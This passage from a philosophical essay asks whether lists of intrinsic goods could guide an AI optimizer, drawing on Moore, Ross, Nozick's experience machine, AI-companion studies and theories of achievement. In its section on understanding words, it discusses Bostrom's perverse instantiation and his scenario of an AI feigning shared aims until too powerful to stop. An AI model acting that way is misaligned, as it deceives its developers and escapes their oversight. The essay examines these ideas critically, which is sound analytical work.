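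Both methods mainly test premise 1, that the list omits some good. Premise 3 also requires the loss to be large, but you can prefer one world to another only slightly.

### Moore's isolated worlds

Moore designed his isolation test to separate what is good in itself from what is merely useful. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he advised us to ask which things we would judge good if they existed alone. Money fails the test because there would be nothing to buy in a universe containing only money.

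Moore's best-known use of the idea is a reply to the utilitarian Henry Sidgwick, who had written that nobody would think it rational to aim at beauty in nature that no human being could ever contemplate. In *Hedonism*, a chapter of *Principia Ethica* (1903), Moore imagines two worlds that no human being can ever see. One has mountains, rivers, sunsets and stars in exquisite proportions, and the other is "simply one heap of filth". Moore thought it better that the beautiful world should exist, and that we would have a duty to produce it if we could achieve nothing better. He hoped to show that unseen beauty is a good, contrary to Sidgwick's principle that the ultimate good must be some feature of human existence.

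This test is hard to run fairly because picturing the heap of filth is a way of looking at it, and the reader's disgust may decide the answer. Moore seems to have changed his mind later. In *Intrinsic Value*, the last chapter of his *Ethics* (1912), he wrote that apparently nothing can be an intrinsic good unless it contains both some feeling and some other form of consciousness, and a beautiful world without any minds contains neither.

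In the same chapter, Moore applies the method to hedonism. He imagines two worlds with equal pleasure, in one of which people also have knowledge and appreciate everything beautiful. A hedonist has no reason to prefer that world, and can't say that a man absorbed in *King Lear* is in a better state of mind than a drunkard who gets just as much pleasure from breaking crockery. Moore finds these results absurd, but admits that he can't prove this to someone who understands the cases and accepts the results.

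Isolation and subtraction can give opposite results for the same good. Moore thought that pleasure by itself, however intense, might not be good at all, but that every good whole might have to include some. This is possible because, in his view, the value of a whole needn't equal the sum of the values of its parts. If he was right on both points, pleasure fails the isolation test, but removing all pleasure from a good world would leave a world that isn't good.

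Isolation also excludes goods that depend on their surroundings. Thomas Hurka's survey *Value Theory* (2014) contrasts a strict view, on which a thing's intrinsic goodness can't depend on its relations to anything else, with a looser view that counts the share of the world's goodness located in the thing. Critics of the strict view point to objects such as Abraham Lincoln's pen, which would be just a pen in an otherwise empty universe. Tucker, in *The Concept of Intrinsic Goodness* (2017), defends Moore and argues that the critics' own definitions rule out these examples. Someone testing a list for an optimizer can avoid the dispute by comparing whole worlds, which keep each good in its surroundings.

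### Ross's universes

Ross built his list of four goods by comparing whole universes. If two universes contain equal pleasure, but people in one are virtuous and people in the other are vicious, the first is better. This shows that virtue is a good, which counts against hedonism. If people are equally virtuous in both, but enjoy themselves in one and suffer in the other, the happier universe is better, so virtue isn't the only good.

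He then keeps the totals of virtue and pleasure equal and changes who gets the pleasure. In one universe the virtuous are happy and the vicious are miserable, and in the other it is the reverse. If a kind man has nine units of pleasure and a murderer has one, swapping their shares leaves the total at ten, so a theory based only on totals can't explain why the swap seems bad. The last two universes are equal in virtue, pleasure and its allocation, but people in one understand the laws of nature better, and he uses this difference to add knowledge to the list.

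Ross's comparisons are clean because each pair differs in only one respect. But they test only the differences he thought of, and his report that he could find no further goods is limited in the same way.

### Haydn and the oyster

Roger Crisp gives a less tidy example in *Mill on Utilitarianism* (1997). You are a soul waiting to be born, and an angel offers you the life of the composer Joseph Haydn, who will write wonderful music, be popular and successful, and die at 77. Alternatively, you can be an oyster whose only experience is a mild pleasure, like floating very drunk in a warm bath. When you ask for Haydn's life, the angel offers to make the oyster's life as long as you like.

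Suppose Haydn's life contains a million units of pleasure and an oyster's life contains one unit a year. If only the amount of pleasure counts, you should choose the oyster's life once it lasts more than a million years, but many people would still rather be Haydn.

Roger Crisp's thought experiment offers a choice between the life of the composer Haydn and the life of an oyster, which contains only mild pleasure but can last as long as you like. It is aimed at the kind of hedonism, usually associated with Jeremy Bentham, that measures pleasures only by their intensity and duration. Haydn's life also contains achievement, friendship and understanding, and any of these might explain why someone would choose it. John Stuart Mill would have said that the higher quality of Haydn's pleasures is enough to explain the choice. The example therefore suggests that Bentham's one-item list omits something,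 but it doesn't identify what. Crisp later defended a form of hedonism.

### The experience machine

In *The Experience Machine*, Nozick (1974) asks whether you should plug into a machine for life. Neuropsychologists would stimulate your brain so that it felt as if you were writing a great novel or making a friend, while you floated in a tank. In a later version, you forget having plugged in, and friendly beings from another galaxy provide machines for everybody, so nobody needs to stay behind to help others.

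Nozick expected readers to refuse to plug into the experience machine. The usual conclusion is that contact with reality is good for us, which would refute hedonism and any other theory that says how well our lives go depends only on how they feel from the inside. This conclusion doesn't strictly follow from the refusal, since people can value something that isn't valuable. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine*, the argument works best as an inference to the best explanation, namely that so many people care about reality because it is worth caring about. The argument fails if something else explains their refusal better.

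Several researchers have looked for such an explanation. De Brigard (2010), in *If you like it, does it matter if it's real?*, reversed the question. As The Chronicle of Higher Education describes it, students imagined being told that their whole lives had been a computer program, and were asked whether they would like to be unplugged. Some versions of the scenario gave no details about the students' real lives. In others, they were really prisoners in a maximum security prison, or multimillionaire artists in Monaco.

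Weijers (2013), in *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, gave Nozick's original case to first-year students and wrote a new one. In the new case, a stranger called Boris has unknowingly spent half his life in a machine and half in reality, and nearly all his most enjoyable experiences happened in the machine. Students had to say whether the machine or reality would be better for Boris from now on. Rowland (2017), in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, changed the story so that Boris would be equally happy either way.

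In *Experience Machine Experiments*, Weijers (2018) presented an updated version of Nozick's case to Americans recruited online. In a second version, the participant's family and friends had all entered their own machines, so staying in reality meant losing them.

| Researcher | Case | Participants | Chose reality |
|---|---|---|---|
| De Brigard | Already in the machine, real life not described | 24 | 54% |
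| De Brigard | Already in the machine, really in prison | 24 | 13% |
| De Brigard | Already in the machine, really an artist in Monaco | 24 | 50% |
| Weijers | Nozick's original | 79 | 84% |
| Weijers | Boris, happier in the machine | 77 | 45% |
| Rowland | Boris, equally happy either way | 81 | 90% |
| Weijers | Updated version of Nozick's case | 140 | 58% |
| Weijers | The same, with family and friends in machines | 101 | 32% |

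### Bias towards the status quo

De Brigard's explanation is status quo bias, an irrational preference for keeping things as they are. Weijers (2013), in *Intuitive Biases in Judgments about Thought Experiments*, describes some of the evidence for it. Students who filled out a survey received a mug or a chocolate bar at random, and only about 10% accepted a free swap. In a study of electricity customers, some had a reliable, expensive service and others had a cheaper, less reliable one. About 60% of each group preferred the service described as their own, and only 6% wanted the other group's.

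Someone who refuses to enter Nozick's experience machine may simply be attached to the life they know, and would be just as attached to it if it were an illusion. De Brigard concludes that the refusal isn't evidence that people value being in touch with reality.

Writers often compare the 84% who chose reality in Nozick's case with the 13% who did in De Brigard's prison version, but a person can value reality without wanting to go to prison for it. When students knew nothing about their real lives, 54% still wanted to leave the machine, even though staying was now the status quo. When De Brigard told students that real life was nothing like the life they knew, 59% preferred to stay. With 24 students in a group, a few different answers would change any of these results considerably.

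Rowland also points out that De Brigard's cases reverse the bias rather than remove it. The bias weakens a wish to stay in the machine as evidence that reality doesn't matter, just as much as it weakens a refusal of the machine as evidence that reality is good.

The case of Boris is better balanced, since he has spent half his life in the machine and half in reality. But the 55% who recommended the machine may have thought that reality was good but that a large gain in pleasure was better. In Rowland's version, where the pleasure is equal, 73 of 81 people recommended reality. Seven of the other eight either seem to have ticked the wrong box or thought the machine would be safer or more pleasant.

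The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that participants couldn't answer that the two lives were equally good. It also objects that Boris gave up nothing by choosing reality, so even someone 99% sure that hedonism is true should choose reality, just in case. The first objection is weak, because Rowland asked people to explain their answers and only one of the 73 said the choice made no difference. The second is better, though most of the explanations expressed the view that reality matters in itself. The experiment therefore gives reasonable support to the claim that a list containing only pleasure omits something. It doesn't show how much the omission matters, because nobody had to give anything up.

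Nozick's original experience machine case makes people give something up, which makes their answers harder to interpret. Stevenson's *Experience machines, conflicting intuitions and the bipartite characterization of well-being* (2018) argues that people who consider these machines weigh pay-offs and trade-offs rather than judge what is valuable. Two people could agree that pleasure and reality are both good and still choose differently.

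### Finding the wrong good

The 2018 surveys raise a different problem. The share of respondents who chose to stay in reality fell from 58% to 32% when doing so no longer meant staying with family and friends. What looked like attachment to reality may largely have been attachment to particular people. If so, a philosopher who responded to Nozick by adding "contact with reality" to a list might have been right that the list was incomplete but added the wrong good. An optimizer following that list could give people accurate beliefs about the world while replacing their friends with strangers.

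Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven (2018) replaced the experience machine with a pill. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 29% of participants favored pleasure when a machine supplied it and 53% when a pill did. The pill changes how people feel but not what they perceive, so someone who takes it still has real friends and a real job. Those who refused it can't have been worried about living in a simulation. They may have wanted feelings that fit their circumstances, such as sadness at a funeral.

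Some participants also reject the terms of the story. About a third of the students who turned down Nozick's machine gave reasons that ignored his instructions, such as a fear that it would break down. Philosophers are no better than other people at accepting the terms. Löhr's *The experience machine and the expertise defense* (2018) reports such failures of imagination in 46% of the philosophers who chose reality and 39% of the other people who did.

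K. Inglis's experiment (2021) comes closest to the omission objection. It describes a future in which every sentient being is attached to a machine that produces constant, heroin-like bliss but no virtual world. An optimizer with only pleasure on its list might well lead to a future like this. Only 5.3% of participants, at a university in China, thought it was a good future that we should try to achieve. Some participants may have found the scene disgusting or assumed that the people in it would be bored, so the result probably overstates how many would reject hedonism on reflection.

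De Brigard (2025) continues the dispute in *Reality Doesn't Matter*, which adds risk aversion to the possible explanations for refusing the experience machine and points to people who find meaning in virtual environments such as *Second Life*.

### Testing Finnis's list

All these cases count most strongly against lists with one entry. Finnis used the experience machine against hedonism himself, and it is no threat to his own list, because a person in the tank has false beliefs and no friends, and so lacks two of his seven goods. To find an omission from his list, we need two worlds with equal amounts of life, knowledge, play, aesthetic experience, friendship, practical reasonableness and religion. Here are five pairs to try:

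- **Simple pleasure.** In one world warm baths feel wonderful. In the other they are just as good for people's health but feel like nothing.
- **Fair shares.** In one world everybody has a similar amount of the seven goods. In the other the totals are the same, but a lucky tenth of the population was born to most of them.
- **Freedom.** In one world people run their own lives. In the other they make the same choices for the same reasons, but a guardian would have stopped anyone who chose differently. It never has to.
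- **Novelty.** In one world each generation writes new songs and asks new questions. In the other each generation learns and enjoys the same ones as its great-grandparents, without knowing that they are old.
- **Unseen beauty.** The two worlds have identical inhabitants, but a planet that nobody will ever see is beautiful in one and a heap of filth in the other.

Simple pleasure is fairly easy to defend as an omission from Finnis's list. There is nothing especially beautiful about the bath, even if Finnis might call it an aesthetic experience. Fair shares can be defended too, because Finnis's detailed theory of justice concerns how people should act, and the example doesn't require anyone to have acted badly. Freedom is harder to defend as an omission, because practical reasonableness includes directing one's own life. But the people under the guardian do direct their own lives, and many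 of us would still rather live without the guardian.

The case for novelty is stronger here than in the repeated day because nobody in this pair forgets anything, whereas the woman's lost memory also damaged her knowledge and her ability to plan. Some readers will think the second world has lost something important, and others will ask why it matters to a child that her great-grandmother loved the same song. People disagree even more about unseen beauty, and Moore himself seems to have changed his mind about it.

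The pairs also make it harder for a defender to absorb a missing good into the list. A defender who says that freedom belongs under practical reasonableness has to explain how the people under the guardian have less practical reasonableness than the others, or else deny that their world is worse.

### What the imaginer doesn't think of

Each of these comparisons began with a candidate. Someone had to think of freedom before imagining two worlds that differed only in freedom.

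In *Value in Ethics and Economics* (1993), Elizabeth Anderson criticises Moore and his friends, who practised his method in a sheltered circle, for overlooking meaningful work, athletic achievement, justice and freedom. People with interesting jobs and secure liberties had little reason to imagine a world without either. A factory worker or a political prisoner would probably have tried different comparisons.

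Moore could answer that he named affection and the enjoyment of beauty only as the greatest goods, and that his method works on freedom once somebody suggests it. He would be right, but he would be conceding Anderson's point that the method tests candidates and doesn't supply them. The results may also depend on who does the testing. In Weijers's 2018 survey, people who were interested in virtual reality, or had recently felt depressed, were more likely to accept the machine, though he tested many possible predictors and hadn't yet corrected for the number of tests.

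A thought experiment can therefore give good reason to believe that a list omits something, but no series of them can prove that the list is complete. If a philosopher tries fifty candidates and finds that none makes a difference, the fifty-first still might. A long search by people with very different lives would justify more confidence than a short one by a few friends at Cambridge, but those people could still test only the candidates they thought of.

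This problem remains if we ask an open question, such as whether anything seems to be missing from a world with Finnis's seven goods in abundance. Nobody can imagine only seven goods. Weijers explains that when a thought experiment gives few details, our intuitions draw on the closest real experiences, which contain many features the description leaves out. A reader asked to picture a world full of friendship may imagine old friends laughing over dinner at a story one of them has told many times. Humor isn't on the list, but the reader has already included it, and so reports that nothing is missing. An optimizer working from the same list would have no such memories to draw on.

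## Can a listed good be produced without its value?

The word "friendship" makes readers think of old friends at dinner because people learn the word from cases like that. Typical friendships combine many valuable features. Friends care about each other, know each other's histories, and choose to spend time together. A one-word entry doesn't specify which of these features matter. An optimizer with limited resources gets the highest score by making whatever fits the entry and takes the fewest resources to produce, and the result may have few of these features.

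Suppose the entry counts friendships. A friendship between two people uses ten units of resources, while one between a person and a chatbot also counts but uses only one. With 1,000 units, the optimizer produces 1,000 chatbot friendships rather than 100 human ones. If the chatbot friendships are hollow, people still lack the good of friendship, even though it is on the list.

Bostrom (2014), in *Superintelligence*, discusses the problems a programmer would face in giving an AI a final goal that matches some human value. His main example is happiness, but he thinks similar problems would arise with justice, freedom or self-development. One problem is "perverse instantiation", in which the AI achieves its goal in a way that the programmer didn't foresee and would hate. The Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies describes several of his cases. An AI with the goal of making people smile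 could tell jokes, but paralyzing their faces in a permanent beaming smile would be more efficient. If the programmers forbid direct interference with facial muscles, the AI could stimulate the brain area that controls them.

Nobody thinks a paralyzed smile is worth having, but a case is harder to judge when people disagree about whether the good lacks its value.

### A perfectly agreeable friend

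A widower might have an AI companion that answers at any hour, remembers every story he tells, and never gets bored or takes offense. If he calls it his best friend, is he missing anything?

Philosophers' accounts of friendship commonly include mutual caring, intimacy and shared activity, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. The companion can play chess with the widower and hear his secrets, so mutual caring is the most doubtful of these. Helton (2026), in *AI and the Degradation of the Human Capacity for Friendship*, argues that a language model can't care about a person for that person's own sake, and can't receive such care either. On this view, the companion isn't the widower's friend, however attached he feels. Helton also thinks that some relationships that imitate friendship are bad in themselves. If so, an optimizer that filled the world with them would make it worse,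 even apart from the loss of the human friendships they replaced.

Weijers and Munn disagree in *Rejecting the appropriate sentimentality criterion*. They think what matters for friendship is good intentions on both sides and mostly rewarding interactions, and that love and other warm feelings are only a sign that these are probably present. If so, friendship with an AI is much more plausible. They add that a company that shuts down a chatbot might in effect be killing some people's friends.

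The companion also never gives anything up. A neighbor who drives the widower to the hospital at three in the morning loses a night's sleep. Her loss matters mainly as evidence that she cares about him more than about her sleep. He doesn't seem to value the loss itself, since he wouldn't want her to be more tired than necessary.

The ability to refuse seems to matter more directly. If the neighbor praises his poem, her praise means something partly because she could have criticized it, and her visits mean something because she could have stayed at home. In the University of Minnesota interview *Has Being Human Fallen Out of Style?*, the philosopher Valerie Tiberius worries about young people who learn about relationships from a flattering chatbot that they can switch off without repercussions. *Against the Possibility of AI-Human Friendship*, from the Oxford Institute for Ethics in AI, makes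 the related argument that if future AIs became able to care about us, they would in effect be our slaves, and a slave can't be a good friend to a master.

An optimizer could program the companion to turn down one request in twenty. The widower would then hear "no" about as often as he does from the neighbor, but the refusals wouldn't express anything the companion wanted.

### What studies of AI companions can tell us

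Researchers can't measure directly whether a friendship is hollow, but they can measure loneliness and dependence. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial in which researchers from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI asked 981 people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to personal topics, impersonal topics or a free choice of topic.

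On average, participants ended the trial slightly less lonely but socialized slightly less with other people. Every group in the trial had a chatbot, so the holidays or the time of year could explain both changes. People who talked to the chatbot for longer each day ended up lonelier and more dependent on it, even allowing for how lonely and dependent they had been at the start. But participants chose how long to talk, so we can't tell whether long conversations made them lonely or growing loneliness made them talk for longer. Most of them also used it very little. The average was 5.3 minutes a day, and the heaviest user averaged under 28.

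Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, tested how a chatbot's manner affects its users. They adjusted a model's internal activity to make five versions, ranging from cold and formal to very eager for a relationship. They randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to these versions, and participants talked to the chatbot every weekday for four weeks. At first, people found the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale, but the gap shrank to 4 points by the twentieth session. The relationship-seeking versions also left people about 6 points sadder when conversations ended and more inclined to seek AI companionship in future. They had no detectable effect on emotional or social health. Across the trial, 23% of participants came to want the AI more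 while liking it less.

Other experiments have found short-term relief. In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024), a week-long study, loneliness averaged 36.6 before a session with a chatbot and was about 7.6 points lower afterward. The study also found that people underestimated how much the chatbot would help. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes an experiment in which an AI companion relieved loneliness about as well as a human stranger did.

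The relief may not last. *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (University of British Columbia, 2026) describes a trial the university led with 296 first-semester students. Every day for two weeks, they texted a randomly chosen fellow student, chatted with a supportive bot called Sam, or wrote one sentence in a journal. Only those who texted another student became less lonely. Sam eased bad moods but did no better than the journal at reducing loneliness.

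Petrova (2026) reports in *Texting a stranger works better to fight loneliness* that Sam expressed more empathy than the human partners did, but students expressed far less empathy towards Sam. The lead researcher, Ruo-Ning Li, suggests that people need the chance to give something back. This fits the idea that friendship requires mutual concern, but there are other possible explanations. The human pairs had met briefly in person, and a fellow student can invite you to a study group. Few of the students were very lonely to begin with, and the senior researcher, Elizabeth Dunn, thinks companions could still help more isolated people.

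The longest of these studies is also the hardest to interpret. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Living with AI Companions*, surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a platform for chatting with invented characters, and surveyed 439 of them again about a year later. Those who stayed more heavily involved with chatbots had lower well-being, which the researchers attributed mainly to spending less time with other people in person. But they measured that time only in the second survey, so some participants may have turned to chatbots because they were already seeing less of their friends. The associations were also small, and 63% of the original participants had dropped out.

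None of these studies could settle whether the widower has a real friend. If a better companion cured his loneliness completely, the result would count as a success in a trial, but Helton would still say that the companion wasn't his friend. Someone with a real friend can also be lonely, for example when the friend has moved abroad. The studies do show why an optimizer shouldn't use demand as its measure of friendship, since Kirk's participants could want more of something they liked less and that did them no detectable good.

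### Knowledge without understanding

An optimizer that maximizes knowledge needs some way to count it. If every true belief counts equally, arithmetic is an easy source, because it supplies endless facts like 70,001 + 1 = 70,002. The optimizer could fill a woman's memory with a million sums and never teach her why the sky is blue. She didn't choose these sums and has no interest in them, unlike a railway enthusiast who treasures an old timetable.

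Beliefs about important subjects can also lack the value of understanding. A person might believe that there is no largest prime number because a reliable machine told her so. She could even recite the proof without being able to fill in a missing step. Someone who understands the proof can see for herself why the claim has to be true, answer a doubter, and use the same idea on another problem.

Frankena's list names true opinion, knowledge, understanding and wisdom separately, which seems to help here. But if true opinion counts as much as understanding, an optimizer will produce whichever takes fewer resources. The full text, which Arbital quotes, includes knowledge and true opinions "of various kinds" and pleasures "of all or certain kinds". Frankena apparently saw that some instances might not count, but his list doesn't specify which.

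It might be cheaper still to store every answer on a server that anyone can consult, instead of putting it in people's heads. For practical purposes the server may be better than memory, and few people mind looking up a phone number. We also say that humanity knows how to build a jet engine, although perhaps no single person could build one alone. But if nobody ever consults the server, it adds nothing to anyone's life. Frankena would agree, since he thought that only the experience of knowing was good in itself.

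### Play without a game

The philosopher Bernard Suits defined playing a game as the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles. If golfers only wanted the ball in the hole, they could carry it there and drop it in. They accept a rule that makes this harder because they want to play golf, which the rule makes possible.

Suppose an optimizer measures play by the hours people spend on it. It might design an app that gives small rewards at unpredictable moments and ends a user's streak if she misses a day. The user taps the screen for six hours. She has hardly any obstacles to overcome, and if she keeps going because she can't stop, her attempt isn't really voluntary. By Suits's definition she is doing little playing, although the optimizer records more hours of play than ever.

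Henderson's *The games we want to be playing* distinguishes achievement players, who want only to win, from striving players, who enjoy the struggle. This distinction makes some cases harder. Suppose an optimizer gives a striving chess player an opponent that fights hard but always loses narrowly on purpose. Her play may still be real, because she is trying to overcome an obstacle she chose, and children enjoy games with parents who let them win. If she found out, she would probably be upset, but mainly because she hadn't earned her victories, and the optimizer can't supply that achievement for her.

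### Adopting the measure

People can also come to prefer the version of a good that lacks its value. In *Value Capture*, Nguyen (2024) describes how a person with rich or half-formed values enters a setting that offers a simplified version of them, often a number, and starts making decisions based on the simplified version. One of Nguyen's relatives went on a long European vacation with two friends who wore Fitbits, which count steps. The friends wouldn't go to the opera because it involved too few steps, and they canceled dinners when they hadn't met their daily goals.

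The words people use for their values can stay the same while this happens, which Nguyen calls application capture. An academic may say sincerely that she cares about truth and understanding, but judge each of her papers by how often others cite it. Someone might say that he values friendship, but judge each friendship by how many days in a row he and his friend have exchanged messages. An optimizer could supply the messages, and he would have no complaint. Asking people whether they are satisfied is therefore a less reliable way to detect hollow goods.

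Warning that a list is incomplete or provisional may not change how people use it. Nguyen, drawing on the anthropologist Sally Engle Merry, recounts that the committee behind the Human Development Index published it with a long report explaining that the ranking grossly oversimplified quality of life. Governments largely ignored the report and became preoccupied with their rank. Frankena's "etc." and Nussbaum's description of her list as a proposal would be at least as easy to ignore.

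Simplified measures aren't always harmful. As Neth points out, they let people make decisions when what they value is too complicated to measure. Nguyen doesn't object to someone who counts steps for a few months, asks whether she feels any healthier, and stops counting if she doesn't. She can do this because she still has her own richer idea of health to compare the number with, whereas an optimizer whose only objective is the list does not.

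### Writing the conditions in

Defenders of a list can reply that an instance of a listed good without its value merely fails to meet a condition the author took for granted. People who list "friendship" don't mean a relationship with something that feels nothing, so they could add that friends must care about each other.

Suppose the author adds this to the list that governs the widower's life. The optimizer builds him a conscious companion that truly cares about him but cannot leave. The author adds that friends must be free to leave, and the optimizer builds one that is free to leave but designed never to want to. The author then requires that nobody design a friend's affections. The optimizer finds a human stranger who will put up with anything, and the widower never has to consider her wishes.

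The defender therefore faces a dilemma. If the entry stays short, hollow instances fit it. If the defender adds conditions, the omission objection applies to them too, because any of them could have been left out. In Arbital's dialogue about worthwhile happiness, for example, the person explains that relationships should be real, and the AI asks what makes a human relationship good. An adequate entry for happiness now needs an account of friendship. The questions continue because each answer contains something that the earlier answers didn't imply.

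However, this regress may be less of a problem than it seems. The widower's stranger is a real person who spends time with him by choice. Their friendship is lopsided, as many ordinary friendships are, but it is much better than his original chatbot. The AI's proposals in Arbital's dialogue also improve as conditions are added, since a human with imaginary friends is presumably better off than one with a wire in the brain. Bostrom's AI makes no such progress, because the programmers only ban one way of producing smiles and never ask for anything that makes smiling worthwhile. An author who keeps adding what is valuable about friendship may still leave something out, but the loss could become small enough to make premise 3 false.

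### Understanding the word

A child who learns the word "friend" from a few examples doesn't need a written rule to exclude statues. A system that understood the word as people do wouldn't need one either, so the regress might never start. Arbital compares specifying worthwhile happiness by hand to writing a formal rule that recognizes pictures of cats, which it calls impossible. But computers now recognize cats very well because engineers train them on examples instead of writing the rule.

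Bostrom answers, in a passage IEET quotes, that an AI may understand what its programmers meant and still not aim at it, because its final goal is whatever they wrote in the code. It would care what they meant only as a means to that goal, perhaps so that it could pretend to share their aims until it was too powerful to stop.

A commenter in *Superintelligence 12*, an online reading group's discussion of the book, objects that the AI can't be so selective. If we tell it to make ten paperclips without killing anyone or preventing the world from going on as usual, and it can't understand the second part, we have no reason to think it can understand the first. This is a good objection to stories in which a brilliant machine misunderstands a simple request. It doesn't refute Bostrom, whose AI understands the whole request but has a goal that someone specified separately. His answer depends on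 how people build the system, and IEET notes that critics have accused this kind of argument of assuming one particular design. If engineers could make an AI pursue friendship as it understands the word, there would no longer be the gap Bostrom describes between what the AI understands and what it pursues.

The AI's understanding would also have to remain accurate under optimization. A program that recognizes cats in ordinary photographs may give its highest score to an image that looks like static to a person. Similarly, a system might classify every existing friendship correctly but go wrong when it searches for the arrangement that scores highest as friendship, because that arrangement may be unlike any of its examples.

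Even if language models grasp human values as well as people do, that doesn't settle such cases, because people disagree about them. Helton, Weijers and Munn all understand the word "friend" but disagree about whether an AI can be one. A system that understood the word equally well would still have to decide whether the widower's companion counted.

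## Which goods can nobody provide for someone else?

Suppose an optimizer understands every word on its list as well as we do, including "achievement". A woman wants to climb Everest. The optimizer could fly her to the summit in an hour, keep her warm and show her the view climbers get. It knows that this wouldn't be an achievement, but it can't give her the achievement because she has to do the climbing herself.

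Some goods depend on their history, because they exist only if the person does, chooses or earns something. Not every good requires this. For example, a surgeon can save the life of an unconscious patient, who is no worse off for having contributed nothing.

### What makes something an achievement?

Bradford (2016), in *Featured Philosop-her*, summarizes the theory of her book *Achievement*. An achievement is a process that ends in some product, and the process has to be difficult and competent. The product needn't be worth anything in itself, since crossing a finish line has no value in itself. Difficulty varies from person to person, so tying shoelaces is an achievement for a man with one arm but not for most people with two.

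Competence means, roughly, that the person knows what she is doing well enough to deserve credit for the result. If an archer shoots badly and a gust of wind blows the arrow into the bull's-eye, she hasn't achieved anything. Bradford allows for some luck, and counts the development of penicillin as an achievement. But an optimizer whose goal is the archer's success could easily cause the hit itself, as the wind did, without her achieving anything.

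Bradford argues that difficulty can make something good, even though people usually try to avoid it. On this view, exercising characteristic human capacities is good. Difficult activities exercise one of these capacities, the will, and competent ones exercise reason. Bradford (2012), in *The Value of Achievements*, adds that the value of the product can't fully account for the value of an achievement, even when the product is a cure for cancer. If an optimizer found the cure, the patients would gain just as much, but no researcher would have found it.

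*Not Always Worth the Effort* (2019) objects that this theory focuses too much on the will. It proposes that an achievement can fully exercise any of a range of human capacities. An example might be a superb poem that a poet writes in ten minutes without struggle. The dispute affects how much an optimizer should help. If effort is essential, making a task easier makes it less of an achievement, but on the rival view it may not. On both views, the poem counts as the poet's achievement only if the poet writes it.

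### Choice, character and love

Practical reasonableness, one of Finnis's seven goods, also depends on what people do for themselves. Suppose a machine picks a woman's career, her friends and her replies to their letters, always choosing better than she would, and she obeys without thinking. Her life may go better in other ways, but she has very little of this good. If she instead asks for the machine's advice, thinks it over and agrees with it, she may have much more of this good even if her life is otherwise exactly the same.

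In *The Idea of Justice* (2009), Sen describes a man, Kim, who decides to stay at home on Sunday. In another version, thugs arrive and order him to stay there. He spends Sunday at home either way. Sen calls this result the "culmination outcome", and contrasts it with the "comprehensive outcome", which includes how the result came about. An optimizer that scores only culmination outcomes would give both Sundays the same score.

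Immanuel Kant argued that nobody can take another person's perfection as an end, because that perfection consists in the other person setting ends by his own idea of duty. I can force you to do something, but not to adopt my goal as yours. Other people can still make a difference, since parents obviously help children become kind. A harder case is an optimizer that edits a cruel man's brain overnight so that he wakes up kind. He deserves no credit for the change. But some people are born with a kind temperament, and we don't usually think their kindness is fake. If virtuous dispositions are good in themselves, as Ross held, the edited man may now have as much of this good as anyone. Virtue seems to depend less on how it came about than achievement does.

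Love is somewhere in between. A matchmaker who introduces two people doesn't spoil their love, even if she was sure they would like each other. A drug that made them adore the next person they saw would be different. The difference seems to be that the matchmaker's couple love each other because of what they have found in each other. It can't just be that their love is chosen, since people don't really choose to fall in love in either case.

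### Taking part in a good

Finnis thinks that people participate in basic goods, and that it is misleading to talk of pursuing or realizing them. A project such as reading a book comes to an end, but someone who reads with curiosity is already participating in knowledge before finishing the book. McCall explains that for Finnis the basic goods are objective, but people have great freedom in how they participate in them. Finnis considers choosing how to participate the main respect in which we are free and responsible.

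If he is right, an optimizer makes a mistake when it treats knowledge or friendship as something to manufacture. The mistake is much more serious for some goods than for others. A surgeon can keep a patient alive without the patient doing anything. A host who drives a guest to see a sunset has done most of the work, though the guest still has to look at it. A person who wants to prove a theorem has to do nearly everything herself.

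### A proof with more and more help

Suppose a graduate student finds the strategy and main ideas for proving a conjecture, and an AI checks her draft and proves two routine lemmas. Nearly everyone would call the theorem hers, as they would if she had found the lemmas in a textbook.

Now suppose she is stuck, and the AI suggests five approaches. She picks one and spends three weeks making it work. She has done difficult work competently, but she didn't have the idea the proof depends on. Finally, suppose she types in the conjecture and the AI returns a complete proof. She may work hard to understand it, and that may be an achievement, but she hasn't proved the conjecture.

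Mathematicians now face all three situations. Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff (2026) surveyed 268 graduate students and postdocs for *Early Career Researcher Responses to AI in Math*. One respondent prefers to guide a proof personally and let AI fill in the details. Another sometimes can't tell whether an idea came from the AI or emerged from discussing the problem with it. A third has published papers that are essentially write-ups of AI-discovered proofs, and thinks the results are nice but is "not proud of them". A fourth compares an AI's proof to a bridge between two mountain peaks, which you can cross, trusting every plank, without ever having touched the rock walls of the valley.

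Some help can increase achievement. Suppose the student has a 20% chance of proving the conjecture alone, and her chance rises steadily with the AI's share of the work, reaching 100% if the AI does everything. Suppose also that a finished proof counts as her achievement in proportion to her own share. If the AI's share is *p*, her expected achievement is (0.2 + 0.8*p*)(1 − *p*), on a scale where 1 means a certain proof that is entirely her own. Her expected achievement is 0.2 if she works alone and peaks at about 0.31 when *p* is 0.375, which gives her an even chance of success. It falls to zero if the AI does everything, although the proof is then certain.

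An optimizer that counts theorems will therefore do the whole proof itself, while one that counts achievements will do three-eighths of it and still get less than a third of the maximum score. Teaching her beforehand might work better, because it improves her chances without taking over any of the proof, but she will need a harder conjecture if the teaching makes this one easy.

The optimizer could also stage a challenge for her. It might already have a proof and leave hints where she will come across them. She can still achieve something this way, just as people do when they finish a climbing wall or a crossword that somebody designed. But staging the success as well as the difficulty undermines the achievement. If the optimizer drops a new hint whenever she is about to fail, so that she can't fail, its persistence explains the result better than her ability does.

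Autonomy is harder to judge when someone else arranges the circumstances of a choice. An optimizer that predicts people very well may know that a certain lecture will lead a student to become a topologist. If it also knows what she would become without the lecture, it will foresee her choice whether or not she attends. So autonomy can't require that nobody foresaw the choice. It might require that the optimizer didn't pick her surroundings to produce a particular choice, or that she would still endorse the choice if she knew what the optimizer had done.

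### How mathematicians feel about it

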